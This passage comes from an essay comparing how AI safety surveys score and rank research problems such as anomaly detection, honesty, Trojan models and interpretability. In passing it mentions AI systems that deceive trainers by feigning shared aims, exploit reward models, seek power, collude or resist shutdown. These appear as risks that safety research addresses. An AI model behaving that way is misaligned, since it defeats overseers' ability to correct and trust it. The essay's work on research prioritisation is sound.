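| 3 | Progress directly reduces risks from more plausible permanent catastrophes | Few related papers consistently appear at leading conferences | A large effort would be highly fruitful, and there are obvious easy gains |

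The last column below, which is not in their table, multiplies the dots, for a maximum of 27.

| Problem | What it involves | Importance | Neglectedness | Tractability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anomaly detection | Spotting unusual inputs or behaviour | 3 | 2 | 3 | 18 |
| Machine learning for cybersecurity | Patching insecure code, detecting attacks | 2 | 3 | 3 | 18 |
| Representative outputs | Getting models to report honestly and with the right confidence | 3 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
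| Hidden model functionality | Finding backdoors and unexpected abilities | 3 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| Value learning | Teaching systems what people value | 3 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| Proxy gaming | Stopping systems from exploiting flaws in a stand-in objective | 3 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| Translating values to action | Getting systems to act on the values they have learned | 2 | 2 | 3 | 12 |
| Black swans and tail risks | Withstanding rare, extreme events | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
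| Informed decision making | Helping leaders to forecast and decide | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Value clarification | Building systems that help settle open ethical questions | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| Unintended consequences | Avoiding side effects that nobody wanted | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| Adversarial robustness | Withstanding deliberate attempts to fool a system | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

The products of the marks for importance, neglectedness and tractability sort the problems into five tiers. They place anomaly detection above proxy gaming, but they don't help a student choose among the five problems that score 12, four of which have identical marks.

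Ties are hard to avoid on a scale this short. Three factors with three levels each allow only ten different products, and Hendrycks and colleagues use the middle level for 22 of their 36 marks. Every problem has two or three dots for importance, so the importance marks of any two problems differ by a factor of at most 1.5. A problem that deserved only one dot would probably not have made the list. The promise scores of O'Brien and colleagues should produce fewer ties, because they are built from averages over several raters.

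### What multiplying the dots assumes

The definitions only put the levels in order, so they do not support multiplying the ratings, which treats three dots as worth exactly three times one dot on every factor. A permanent catastrophe, for example, could easily be far more than twice as important as a temporary one.

Suppose one, two and three dots for importance are worth 1, 10 and 100, while the other factors keep their values. Anomaly detection then scores 600, the four problems with three dots for importance and two for everything else score 400, and machine learning for cybersecurity scores 90. Cybersecurity falls from joint first to sixth, even though every problem has the same number of dots as before.

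The bottom of the table is just as sensitive. A problem on which researchers can make almost no progress should score close to zero for tractability, but one dot counts as a third of the maximum. If one dot for tractability were worth 0.1, value clarification and unintended consequences would score 0.6 instead of 6 and fall below adversarial robustness.

Part of the ranking is the same whatever numbers the dots stand for, as long as more dots are worth more. A problem with at least as many dots as another on every factor, and more on at least one, always ranks higher. This determines the order of 31 of the 66 pairs. Another 8 pairs have identical marks, and the order of the remaining 27 depends on the numbers. Anomaly detection and cybersecurity are the only problems that no other problem outranks in this way, so one of them always comes first. Adversarial robustness always ranks below nine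 others.

A reader who accepts the marks can rely on that much. But the marks themselves are open to question, and one dot fewer for tractability would move anomaly detection from the top tier to the large group of problems at 12.

### The limits the authors set

Hendrycks and colleagues offer the table only as a rough sketch, and they add a caveat that almost reverses the order for some readers. They think newcomers may be more useful on popular problems with ready-made tasks than on problems where conceptual bottlenecks persist. By that reasoning, adversarial robustness, which is last in the table, could be a sensible first project, and value clarification a poor one. The dots don't account for a researcher's skills, which also affect how much good the work will do.

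They also insist that the three factors do not define a strategy. Their suggested strategy has four parts: training people who can put safety measures into practice, building a research community, establishing protocols such as adversarial testing, and forming alliances among universities, companies and governments. Most of this does not appear among the 12 problems, so rating the problems could not have produced it.

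Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, come closer to endorsing the multiplication. They advise choosing problems by the product of importance, neglectedness and tractability, not by neglectedness alone. But they intend this for individuals deciding where to add effort, and do not think it suits whole communities or grantmakers.

### The ratings of 2022

*Open Problems in AI X-Risk* (Woodside and Hendrycks, June 2022), posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, gives a second set of ratings. "X-risk" is short for existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The post again rates 12 areas with one to three dots, but the areas are slightly different from those in the first set. The ratings below are for importance, neglectedness and tractability, in that order.

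| Problem in 2021 | Marks | Product | Counterpart in 2022 | Marks | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anomaly detection | 3, 2, 3 | 18 | Anomaly detection | 3, 2, 2 | 12 |
| Machine learning for cybersecurity | 2, 3, 3 | 18 | Machine learning for cyberdefence | 2, 3, 3 | 18 |
| Hidden model functionality | 3, 2, 2 | 12 | Trojan horse models (models with backdoors) | 3, 2, 2 | 12 |
| Representative outputs | 3, 2, 2 | 12 | Honest AI | 3, 3, 2 | 18 |
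| | | | Interpretable uncertainty | 2, 1, 2 | 4 |
| Informed decision making | 2, 2, 2 | 8 | Machine learning for improving epistemics | 2, 3, 2 | 12 |
| Value clarification | 2, 3, 1 | 6 | Value clarification | 3, 3, 1 | 9 |
| Adversarial robustness | 2, 1, 2 | 4 | Adversarial robustness | 3, 1, 2 | 6 |

Four of the new areas have no single counterpart. Power-averseness, or discouraging systems from gaining more power than they need, scores 18. Implementing moral decision-making, which partly overlaps with value learning and translating values to action, also scores 18. Cooperative AI scores 9. Transparency, largely another name for interpretability, comes last with 3.

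The largest shift comes from splitting an entry. In 2021 the entry on representative outputs covered both honesty and calibration (stating confidence that matches how often one is right). Rated separately, honesty shares first place and the uncertainty work comes second to last. Part of the difference may reflect changed opinions, but the two topics also differ in how many people work on them, which a single rating had to average out.

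Value clarification is the clearest case of a changed importance rating, but the argument for its importance hardly changed. Commenting on the 2021 paper, Hendrycks wrote in the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of research in the field, that people who decide badly which values to pursue "may lock in or destroy what is of value". Woodside and Hendrycks give the same reason in almost the same words.

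The readership had changed, however. Hendrycks explained in the newsletter that he and his co-authors had written for machine-learning researchers, and had kept existential risk implicit or used the phrase "permanent catastrophe" to avoid alienating them. The forum post was for people who already took existential risk seriously. The change in readership may explain the extra dot, but only in part, because the 2021 levels already referred to permanent catastrophes.

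The scale probably changed too. In 2021 a problem got a third dot for importance if it reduced "more plausible" permanent catastrophes, and cautious authors would understandably hesitate to count the lock-in of bad values as one. The 2022 post does not define the levels. It gives nine of its 12 areas three dots for importance, against five in 2021, which fits a looser standard. Because so many areas tie on importance, the 2022 order depends mostly on neglectedness and tractability.

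Anomaly detection's tractability rating fell from three dots to two, which looks more like a change of judgement. Woodside and Hendrycks's reason is that detecting anomalies in images is one of the hardest problems in image understanding. Progress had been even slower than on adversarial robustness, though they allow that this could be because fewer people were working on it. Neither the readership nor the emphasis on extinction has much bearing on these reasons. The raters also changed, since only Hendrycks, of the four authors they name for the 2021 paper, took part in the second round.

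Woodside and Hendrycks give a short reason for each mark, which Hendrycks and colleagues did not. Their reasons for neglectedness rest on several kinds of evidence. For power-averseness they count people ("just a handful"), and for transparency they cite funding. For cyberdefence they say that security researchers lack computing power, which does not measure how little work exists. For anomaly detection they compare citations. Its most cited paper had somewhat more than 1,000, while one paper on adversarial robustness had more than 10,000. Giving anomaly detection two dots and adversarial robustness one implies that adversarial robustness receives twice as much work, but citations, though a crude measure, suggest a gap closer to tenfold.

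A reader challenged another of these marks in the comments. Woodside and Hendrycks had given cooperative AI three dots for neglectedness because few researchers worked on it. The commenter pointed out that Google Scholar had indexed nearly 10,000 papers in 2020 alone on multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several systems learn by trial and error in a shared environment. The mark therefore depends on whether those papers help to make systems cooperate safely, a judgment that the dots do not show.

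Woodside and Hendrycks say they find some areas more promising than others, but they decline to argue for a single overriding one because they favor diversification.

### How well the neglectedness marks last

Neglectedness ratings go out of date as researchers move between problems. Woodside and Hendrycks expected this to happen to honesty, which they thought would easily interest machine-learning researchers. The 2021 ratings are now five years old, and the poll by O'Brien and colleagues can't be used to check them because it didn't rate neglectedness separately. A proper update would repeat the 2021 test and count papers on each problem at the leading conferences in 2025 and 2026.

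Under these definitions, general growth in safety research would push problems towards the middle mark of two dots for neglectedness. A problem loses its third dot once more than a few papers on it appear regularly, but it falls to one dot only if it becomes one of the ten most researched topics. If every problem with three dots for neglectedness in 2021 now had two, cybersecurity would drop from 18 to 12, leaving anomaly detection alone at the top.

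The same change to the 2022 ratings would be more damaging. Four areas now tie for first place at 18. Seven areas have three dots for neglectedness, and if each lost one, six areas would tie for first at 12. A table of this kind becomes less useful for choosing a problem as the field becomes less neglected.

### Notes on hazards and side effects

Hendrycks and colleagues include two more tables, which use check marks instead of dots. One shows which of four kinds of risk each problem reduces, from the reliability of a single system to the workings of institutions. The other shows which of five kinds of hazard each problem addresses, such as attackers or rare events.

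The checks show how many hazards a problem addresses, but a problem can matter a great deal because of just one hazard, so counting checks is a poor way to rank the problems. Anomaly detection addresses all five hazards and value learning only one, yet both have three dots for importance. Value clarification addresses four hazards and has two dots.

Woodside and Hendrycks discuss "capabilities externalities", the extent to which progress on a safety problem would also make systems more powerful in general. They leave out areas where researchers could not avoid such gains, and they prefer honesty to the broader goal of truthfulness because a model also becomes more truthful by knowing more. For the same reason, they call work on forecasting and decision-making tentative, and say that researchers should be discouraged from it if it starts to improve general capabilities.

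The product of the dots is never negative, so it cannot show when a project's side effects outweigh its benefits. Such a project would still score at least 1, and a very neglected one might score 9 or more. Raters therefore have to use side effects to filter projects before multiplying, or subtract a separate amount for them afterwards. Critch and Krueger discuss side effects in prose but leave the subtraction to readers.

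### Tractable and fundamental problems

Another kind of note concerns what sort of solution a problem could have. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) examines RLHF, the main method developers then used to make chatbots behave well. In RLHF, people judge a system's outputs, for instance by picking the better of two answers. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements, then train the system itself, called the policy, to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

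Casper and colleagues label each of the 23 problems they find as tractable or fundamental. A problem is tractable if better methods could reasonably deal with it within RLHF. It is fundamental if overcoming it would require a method that is no longer RLHF. (One sentence of theirs reads as if RLHF could fully solve the fundamental problems, but their discussion section makes clear that they mean the opposite.)

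| Stage | Tractable | Fundamental | Example of a tractable problem | Example of a fundamental problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | 6 | 4 | Evaluators make careless mistakes | People cannot judge very difficult tasks well |
| Reward model | 1 | 4 | Testing a reward model is expensive | A system exploits the reward model's errors |
| Policy | 4 | 2 | Training makes outputs less varied | Systems gain by seeking power |
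| Training both models together | 2 | 0 | Errors in the reward model build up | None |

In the ratings above, tractability means how much progress extra effort would produce. Here, "tractable" means that a problem can be solved within one method, even if progress on it is very hard. Casper and colleagues class vulnerability to deliberate attacks as tractable, while conceding that guaranteed protection against realistic attackers has so far proved intractable in practice. They propose thorough and expensive testing to address the difficulty of testing reward models.

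Casper and colleagues stress that researchers can make useful progress on a fundamental problem without solving it. Suppose that systems exploiting their reward models cause 1,000 units of harm, and that $1 million spent on better methods would remove 5 percent of it. Biased data collection, a tractable problem, causes 100 units of harm, and the same sum would remove 30 percent. The money would prevent 50 units of harm if spent on the fundamental problem and 30 if spent on the tractable one, so it would be a mistake to put the second problem first just because it is tractable.

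The boundary between tractable and fundamental problems is also uncertain. Casper and colleagues call it soft, and in their appendix they describe five of the 23 classifications as marginal, two on the tractable side and three on the fundamental side. They also class as fundamental the problem that a single reward function cannot represent a diverse society. This further case fits the definition badly because, as they explain, the problem is a limitation of AI alignment in general. A reader who took the label literally would look for a replacement for RLHF, but the replacement would face the same problem.

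The division is most useful to a company that has decided to keep using RLHF. For the 13 tractable problems, improving the training may be enough. For the 10 fundamental ones, the company also needs safeguards outside RLHF, such as monitoring or independent audits, however good its training becomes. The labels do not rank the problems within either group, and which group comes first depends on the reader's aim. A student who wants a problem that can be solved within RLHF will start with the tractable group, while a researcher looking for a successor to RLHF will start with the fundamental one.

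## Why the problems are hard to put in order

Hendrycks and colleagues scored all 12 of their problems but declined to rank them. One possible reason is that safety problems are hard to rank. They depend on one another, recommending a problem can draw too many researchers to it, and researchers who fear different harms value the same work differently. Any ranking also goes out of date. These difficulties are all real to some extent, but they mostly limit which kinds of ranking are useful and give little reason not to rank the problems at all.

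### Layers of protection

Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that safety requires research in all four of their areas. A system with good aims can still go wrong in a freak event, attackers can take over the software it runs on, and people need to watch for unexpected abilities. They compare the areas to slices of Swiss cheese standing one behind another, a picture they call highly simplified. Every slice has holes, but a hazard gets through only where the holes line up.

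Even if every layer of defense is needed, the layers can differ in how much the next improvement to each is worth, so it may still be possible to rank them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) includes the complaint that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". It also gives the rule for working this out. If layers fail independently, the chance that an attack gets past all of them is the product of their separate chances of missing it.

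Suppose four layers fail with chances of 0.5, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The table shows how the joint risk shifts when a single layer's chance of failure changes.

| Change | Chance that all layers fail |
|---|---|
| None | 0.005 |
| First layer improves from 0.5 to 0.4 | 0.004 |
| Last layer improves from 0.1 to 0.05 | 0.0025 |
| Funders abandon the first layer | 0.01 |
| Funders abandon the last layer | 0.05 |

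If the two improvements cost the same, the one to the last layer is the better investment, although it removes only half as many percentage points. The layers' failure rates multiply, so halving any one of them halves the joint risk. The next dollar should go to the layer where it buys the largest proportional cut. That may not be the strongest layer, because cutting a failure rate from 0.1 to 0.05 may cost far more than cutting one from 0.5 to 0.25.

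In this example, abandoning a layer at least doubles the risk, so the money saved would have to cut another layer's failure rate by more than half to be worth it. The layered picture is therefore a good argument against dropping an area, but it is still possible to rank areas for the next investment.

The calculation depends heavily on whether safety techniques fail independently. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten techniques that each fail 10 percent of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If the failures are perfectly correlated, all ten fail together 10 percent of the time, and the last nine techniques add no protection.

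Dung and Mai then compare seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that could defeat them. Three techniques that fit easily into current training practice could be defeated by the same five conditions. These techniques are training on people's judgements (RLHF), training on an AI system's judgements, and using a weaker supervisor to train a stronger system. All three could fail, for example, if a system learned early on to pretend that it shared its trainers' aims.

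Two other techniques, debate and representation engineering, overlap much less. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. In representation engineering, researchers find the internal activity that corresponds to a concept such as honesty and alter it directly. Dung and Mai judge that only one of the seven conditions clearly defeats both, which is that the system may generalise from its safety training in dangerous ways. They therefore recommend much more research on fitting debate into standard training, with representation engineering as a further layer of protection.

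They call their analysis highly exploratory, and they base it on argument rather than on tests of the techniques in combination. Their table and text are inconsistent about whether deception and collusion are weaknesses of iterated amplification. Whether debate works in practice is also an open question.

Overlap between the failures of different safety techniques can change how they should be ranked, but it doesn't make ranking impossible. Suppose developers already use a technique that fails 10 percent of the time. Candidate A fails only 5 percent of the time, but always in cases where the existing technique fails too. Candidate B fails 30 percent of the time, independently of the existing technique. If developers add A, both techniques will fail together 5 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent if they add B. B is therefore the better addition, though a ranking by individual reliability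 would put A first.

A problem can also rank higher because progress on it helps with other problems. Hendrycks and colleagues note that anomaly detection helps to catch systems that exploit flaws in their objectives, spot suspicious network activity and trigger fail-safes. Woodside and Hendrycks give it three dots for importance because it touches many other problems. If a better detector cut the failure rates of two layers by a fifth each, the risk of both failing together would fall by 36 percent, more than if either layer's failure rate alone were cut by 30 percent.

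### Crowding

Even a correct ranking can do harm if too many people act on it at once, which is why Hendrycks and colleagues warn about overcrowding.

Suppose 100 newcomers choose between two empty areas, the first with a weight of 2 and the second with a weight of 1. Each area's output is its weight multiplied by the square root of the number of people in it, so each extra person adds less than the one before.

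| Newcomers in first and second area | Output of first | Output of second | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 0 | 20.0 | 0 | 20.0 |
| 98 and 2 | 19.8 | 1.4 | 21.2 |
| 80 and 20 | 17.9 | 4.5 | 22.4 |
| 50 and 50 | 14.1 | 7.1 | 21.2 |

If a ranking gives only the order and all 100 people choose the first area, they produce 20. That is less than the 21.2 they would produce with no ranking if they spread out evenly. A ranking that also gave proportions would put 80 people in the first area and 20 in the second, for the best total of 22.4.

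The loss disappears if a few people ignore the advice. With 98 people in the first area and 2 in the second, the total is the same as for an even split, and with anywhere from 51 to 97 in the first area it is higher. In this example, then, a bare ranking does harm only if almost everyone follows it. That seems unlikely, because students also choose problems for other reasons, such as their skills, their supervisors or the jobs on offer.

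The result also depends on how much the weights differ. If the weights were 1.2 and 1, the best split would be about 59 to 41, and sending more than about 68 people to the first area would be worse than an even split. If the weights were 5 and 1, even sending all 100 people to the first area would beat an even split, by 50 to 42.4. A ranking without weights is therefore most dangerous when the top items are nearly equal, because readers can't see how small the gap is.

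The square root is also an assumption. With weights of 2 and 1, sending everyone to the first area beats an even split if doubling the number of people in an area raises its output by more than 50 percent. Under the square root, doubling raises it by 41 percent. Hendrycks and colleagues don't estimate how quickly returns fall, and the rate probably differs between areas. A new area may need several groups before any of them makes much progress, in which case some concentration would help.

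If the newcomers arrived one by one, and each joined whichever area offered the greater gain at the time, they would end up close to the 80–20 split without anyone stating proportions. Crowding becomes a problem when many people commit to an area based on the same list before anyone revises it. Doctoral students are more exposed to this risk than funders who make two-year grants.

Authors can take proportions into account in a ranking without working out a full budget. Critch comes close to doing this for one area in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, which scores ten areas on neglect and other criteria, each out of 10. He gave research on how people and robots interact a neglect score of 4 for 2020, although it was already well established, because he thinks nearly the whole field of AI should eventually move towards it. He suggested a score of 3 instead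 for readers who want a small area where an early arrival can have a strong influence. The higher score reflects how far the area is from the size he thinks it should have, which matters more than its current size to a newcomer who wants to avoid crowding.

### Which harm, and how soon

How important a researcher considers an area depends on what they think will go wrong. For his other scores, for example, Critch rated each area by how much further work on it would help prevent AI from causing harm on the scale of human extinction, and he called the ratings entirely subjective. The table compares five of them with the importance dots for the closest areas in the lists that Hendrycks co-wrote.

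| Area scored by Critch | Helpfulness, out of 10 | Closest area in the lists of 2021 and 2022 | Importance, out of 3 dots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference learning | 1 | Value learning (2021) | 3 |
| Robustness to changed conditions | 1 | Black swans and tail risks (2021) | 2 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | 2 | Cooperative AI (2022) | 3 |
| Minimising side effects | 4 | Unintended consequences (2021) | 2 |
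| Interpretability | 8 | Transparency (2022) | 3 |

Critch puts work on side effects above teaching systems what people want, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues put them in the opposite order, giving value learning three dots and unintended consequences two.

Critch thinks most of the danger over the coming decades and centuries comes from many AI systems and institutions interacting in ways that nobody can follow. He thinks getting one system to do what one user wants does little to reduce this danger and may increase it, because companies could then deploy powerful systems sooner, leaving governments less time to agree on treaties. Companies also have strong commercial reasons to learn what customers want without help from safety researchers. Hendrycks and colleagues put more weight on individual systems, which they say may be unsafe in themselves if their aims do not match human values.

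Part of the reversal arises because the two areas don't match perfectly. Critch mainly means models of what consumers will buy or click on, while value learning, as Hendrycks and colleagues describe it, includes wellbeing, fairness and the law. Woodside and Hendrycks share some of Critch's suspicion. They discourage research on learning people's preferences about particular tasks, arguing that people prefer smarter models and the work would therefore make systems more capable.

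Views on cooperation between AI systems are easier to compare because both sides discuss the same possibility. Woodside and Hendrycks worry about a single system that seeks power, and hope that other systems could cooperate to restrain it. They give the area three dots for importance. Critch worries that machines that cooperate well with one another could gradually shut people out. He thinks cooperation is probably the most useful part of multi-agent research, but still gives the area 2 out of 10. Each side recognizes the other's concern, and Woodside and Hendrycks warn researchers against methods that would also help systems collude. The two sides disagree about which danger is greater, and experiments are unlikely to settle that soon.

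Much of Critch's ranking depends on his expectation that economic, social and political pressure will lead companies to sell powerful, controllable AI widely instead of keeping it to themselves. He admits that he may be wrong and welcomes research for the other case. If one company or government did keep such a system to itself, that system's aims would matter far more, and preference learning ought to move up his list.

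Assumptions about timing can reverse a ranking in the same way. Critch wants computer scientists to prepare methods that regulators will need over the next 10 to 30 years, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues emphasise problems likely to become harder within the decade. Suppose one project takes 3 years and would cut the risk of disaster by 2 percentage points, and another takes 12 years and would cut it by 6. If dangerous systems arrive after the first project is finished but before the second is, the second is too late to help. The second project is therefore the better choice only if the chance of that happening is below two thirds. Two people who agree on everything else about the projects will rank them differently if one puts that chance at 50 percent and the other at 80.

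Authors can deal with much of this difficulty by stating the harm and the date they have in mind. O'Brien and colleagues' expert poll, for example, gave every respondent the same threshold for severe harm. A survey could also rank problems separately for disasters caused by a single system and disasters caused by many systems interacting, and let readers choose between the rankings. Two rankings would take more space than one, but they would show which problems are near the top of both.

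Rankings might agree on interpretability if they considered only importance. Critch gives it 8 out of 10, and Woodside and Hendrycks give it three dots, but for different reasons. Critch mainly wants institutions that rely on AI to remain legible to one another so that they can cooperate, while Woodside and Hendrycks want to uncover deception inside a model.

Transparency came last in the 2022 list because Woodside and Hendrycks thought it was well funded and tended to miss its own goals. In 2020, Critch thought it was still fairly neglected for its value. So fear of different threats explains only some of the disagreement about where an area belongs, and ranking areas separately for each threat would not remove all of it.

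### Orders that go out of date

Hendrycks and colleagues end their survey by noting that researchers have already discarded some safety problems and found new ones, and that nobody knows what will come next. A ranking that was right when it was written can become outdated.

Interpretability provides an example. *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team* (Nanda, 2024) gives the two main goals of Google DeepMind's interpretability team in April 2024. They were to do more basic science on sparse autoencoders, a technique missing from Nanda's list of projects, and to apply them to larger models.

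By the end of November 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had changed its priorities. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes the team's pivot over the previous year away from trying to fully reverse-engineer models. The team now chooses problems that bear directly on making very advanced AI go well and that suit its particular skills, and it measures progress on stand-in tasks with clear results. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, drew on Anthropic's work on models that recognise when someone is testing them. In that work, a simple way of adjusting a model's internal activity was more effective than more complex methods.

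This is one team at one company, and it considered its own strengths when choosing problems, so its new priorities may not suit everyone. It also kept working on interpretability when it changed its approach. A ranking of interpretability methods based on this team's views in April 2024 would have needed revision within 20 months, though a ranking of whole research areas could have stayed the same.

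Critch allowed for some change over time by giving each area a neglect score for 2015, 2020 and, as a forecast, 2030. The table multiplies his helpfulness score by each of these, which he did not do himself, so the maximum is 100. It leaves out preference learning, robustness to changed conditions and multi-agent reinforcement learning, which never score above 10.

| Area | 2015 | 2020 | 2030 (forecast) |
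|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability of AI systems and their makers | 64 | 56 | 40 |
| Interpretability | 64 | 48 | 16 |
| Computational social choice (algorithms for group decisions) | 49 | 35 | 28 |
| Fairness | 42 | 18 | 12 |
| Human-robot interaction | 30 | 24 | 18 |
| Agent foundations (the theory of what it is to act and decide) | 27 | 24 | 21 |
| Minimising side effects | 24 | 20 | 16 |

Interpretability falls from joint first in 2015 to joint fifth in 2030, entirely because Critch expected companies to take it up for their own purposes. Fairness drops from fourth to seventh. Accountability stays at the top, and the three omitted areas stay at the bottom. If his scores are roughly right, a reader in 2030 could still rely on a ranking from 2020 for the first area and the last three, but not for the areas in between.

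The real changes could be larger, because Critch kept each area's helpfulness fixed. He says he might lose enthusiasm for interpretability if commercial and military aims came to dominate it. New evidence about what works would also change the scores, and the table does not account for tractability.

Rankings go out of date, so they should be dated and revised, but this is a poor reason not to publish them. Unranked lists go out of date too, as Nanda's collection of projects did before he stopped recommending it. How much this matters depends on how long the reader must commit. A company team can change direction within a year, and a foundation can revise its priorities with each round of grants. A doctoral student needs a ranking that will still hold in four or five years, and so should give more weight to importance than to neglectedness, which can change faster.

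Possible changes are also a reason to continue some low-ranked work. Dung and Mai recommend keeping alignment methods in reserve so that, if systems trained in the current way come to strongly resist being shut down, developers can switch to a training method that makes this less likely.

Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that researchers will need a reserve method, one they have no use for now. It would then be worth 50 units if they had kept working on it and 10 if they had to start afresh. Continuing the work is worth 8 units, 20 percent of the 40-unit difference, which could place it above a project certain to yield 6. A ranking based only on present conditions would assign the reserve method no value.

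## Why documents with many authors stop short of an order

Some difficulties of ranking, such as crowding and disagreement about threats, affect lone authors as much as groups, but groups also have difficulties of their own. The closest thing to a controlled comparison is Andrew Critch's writing from 2020, when he covered the same subject first with a co-author and then alone. In the preface to their report on 29 research directions, Critch and Krueger say they do not "argue for any particular prioritization among the research directions presented here". Later that year, Critch posted a table that scores each of ten research areas out of ten.

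### Critch with and without a co-author

Besides helpfulness and neglect, Critch scored each area for educational value, meaning how much more effective a researcher worried about human extinction would become by studying or working in it. Six of the ten areas illustrate the range of scores.

| Area | Helpfulness | Educational value | Neglect in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability | 8 | 3 | 7 |
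| Interpretability | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Computational social choice | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| Human-robot interaction | 6 | 7 | 4 |
| Agent foundations | 3 | 8 | 8 |
| Preference learning | 1 | 4 | 1 |

Even one author's scores do not produce a single order. Of the ten areas Critch scored, agent foundations has the highest educational value but comes seventh for helpfulness. Accountability ties for first on helpfulness and comes last on educational value. Critch left the sorting to readers. His table runs from the least to the most socially complex areas, which he thinks roughly matches rising importance and neglect.

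The joint report gives transparency and preference learning about two pages each, but Critch scored interpretability 8 for helpfulness and preference learning 1. He formed most of these views during the two years he spent writing and thinking about the report, so a lack of opinions on his part can't explain why the report doesn't rank its problems.

The comparison is imperfect because Critch's table covers areas, meaning topics that already have groups of people working and publishing on them, while the joint report covers directions in which he would like such areas to move. Preference learning as a whole could deserve a 1 while one well-chosen direction within it deserves a much higher score. His helpfulness scores also account for everyone who might use the results, including people whose projects make things worse. The joint report explains how each direction could serve safety and discusses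 harmful uses separately, so it can include a direction whose area scores badly.

Critch's tone and outlet were different too. He says he wrote the post with essentially "zero deference" to other researchers, which is unusual among academics, and that some people might find it rude. He gives research on robustness to changed conditions a 1 for helpfulness and writes that the field seems collectively blind to the consequences of the technologies it will help to build. A survey co-written by a robustness researcher would be unlikely to include that remark. Critch hoped an unpolished post would make other people less inhibited, and said he might write a more deferential version someday.

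The scores are also Critch's alone, so they can't show whether he and Krueger disagreed. The joint report may lack a ranking because they disagreed, because one of them didn't want to score anything, or because both thought personal opinions didn't belong in a formal report.

### Scores and the number of authors

Among the documents that share authors or subject matter with Critch's two, scores are more common in those with few authors, as expected if the size of the group matters.

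| Document | Year | Authors or contributors | Scores or order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critch | 2020 | 1 | Scores out of ten |
| Critch and Krueger | 2020 | 2 | None |
| Woodside and Hendrycks | 2022 | 2 | One to three dots |
| Hendrycks and Mazeika | 2022 | 2 | One to three dots |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | 2021 | 4 | One to three dots |
| Sharkey and colleagues | 2025 | 29 | None |
| Anwar and colleagues | 2024 | 42 | None |
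| *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* | 2025 | More than 100 | None |
| *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* | 2026 | More than 100 | A loose top tier |

No document with more than four authors has scores. But three of the four scored documents share an author, Dan Hendrycks, so this pattern could be due to the habits of two people, Critch and Hendrycks, as easily as to the size of the group. The two sets of dots from 2022 support that reading, because all 36 marks are the same even though Hendrycks had a different co-author each time. Either his co-authors agreed with him closely, or the marks are mostly his.

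Hendrycks also contributed to both Singapore documents, which contain no marks of this kind. This is weak evidence that a large group makes scoring harder, because he may never have had the chance to propose any marks. He was one of more than 100 contributors and was not on the committee that ran either process.

### Combining several orders

Suppose that three authors do want to publish an order of three problems, and that each has a firm view.

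| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author 1 | A | B | C |
| Author 2 | B | C | A |
| Author 3 | C | A | B |

Suppose three authors are ranking problems A, B and C. Authors 1 and 3 put A before B, authors 1 and 2 put B before C, and authors 2 and 3 put C before A. Whichever problem the group puts first, two of the three authors prefer the same other problem to it. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, described such cycles in the 18th century.

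Cycles are probably uncommon. Each author can order three problems in six ways, so three authors can produce 216 combinations, of which 12 form a cycle. If the authors picked their orders at random, a cycle would occur about 6 percent of the time. The chance rises with the number of problems but falls when authors share some opinions, as colleagues in one field usually do. A cycle is unlikely to have stopped any particular survey from ranking its problems, and the idea that the risk of one deterred anybody is only an inference.

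The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the trouble extends beyond majority voting. His theorem covers rules that turn any set of individual orders into a consistent group order and respect unanimous preferences. With three or more options, every such rule either follows one person whatever the others think, or lets the group's choice between two options depend on where people rank a third.

Scores avoid this because they also record how strongly people feel. Suppose each of the three authors rates the problems out of ten, in line with their own order.

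| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author 1 | 9 | 8 | 2 |
| Author 2 | 4 | 9 | 5 |
| Author 3 | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| Mean | 7.0 | 6.0 | 5.3 |

A has the highest mean and C the lowest, although two of the three authors prefer C to A. The result also depends on how each author uses the scale. If author 3 had given A a 3 instead of an 8, that author's order would still be C, A, B, but A's mean would fall to 5.3 and B would come first.

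Disagreement over the order matters less in a poll, because the respondents do not sign the result. O'Brien and colleagues could sort sub-areas by their experts' average ratings and report separately how far the experts agreed. A survey's co-authors would all have their names on an order that most of them might want to change.

An unranked list includes each author's favourite problem without placing any of them last. But such a list grows with the number of authors unless they also agree on criteria for inclusion.

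Even without a joint order, a group could print its members' separate orders side by side. Three short columns would show readers that each problem has a strong supporter and that no joint order exists. Columns for 42 authors would be unwieldy, but a small table could show how many authors put each problem in their top five. The difficulty of voting is therefore a reason to leave out a joint order, but a poor reason to give readers no information about the authors' preferences.

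### Disclaimers and limitations

Sharkey and colleagues wrote their survey while working at about 18 organisations. They say that Apollo Research, the AI safety organisation where the lead author worked, synthesised their views on behalf of Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder. They add that the survey does not necessarily reflect the views of any individual author or institution.

With such a disclaimer, each author would risk little by agreeing to a ranking, since nobody would have to defend it. The ranking would also be less useful to readers, who could not tell whose judgement it was based on. This matters less for an unranked list, because a specialist can check whether a problem is real and unsolved without knowing who added it, while a problem's rank is much harder to check.

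The lack of a ranking is more striking because Schmidt Sciences was involved. A funder has a more obvious use for a ranking than almost any other reader, so a lack of demand probably doesn't explain the omission.

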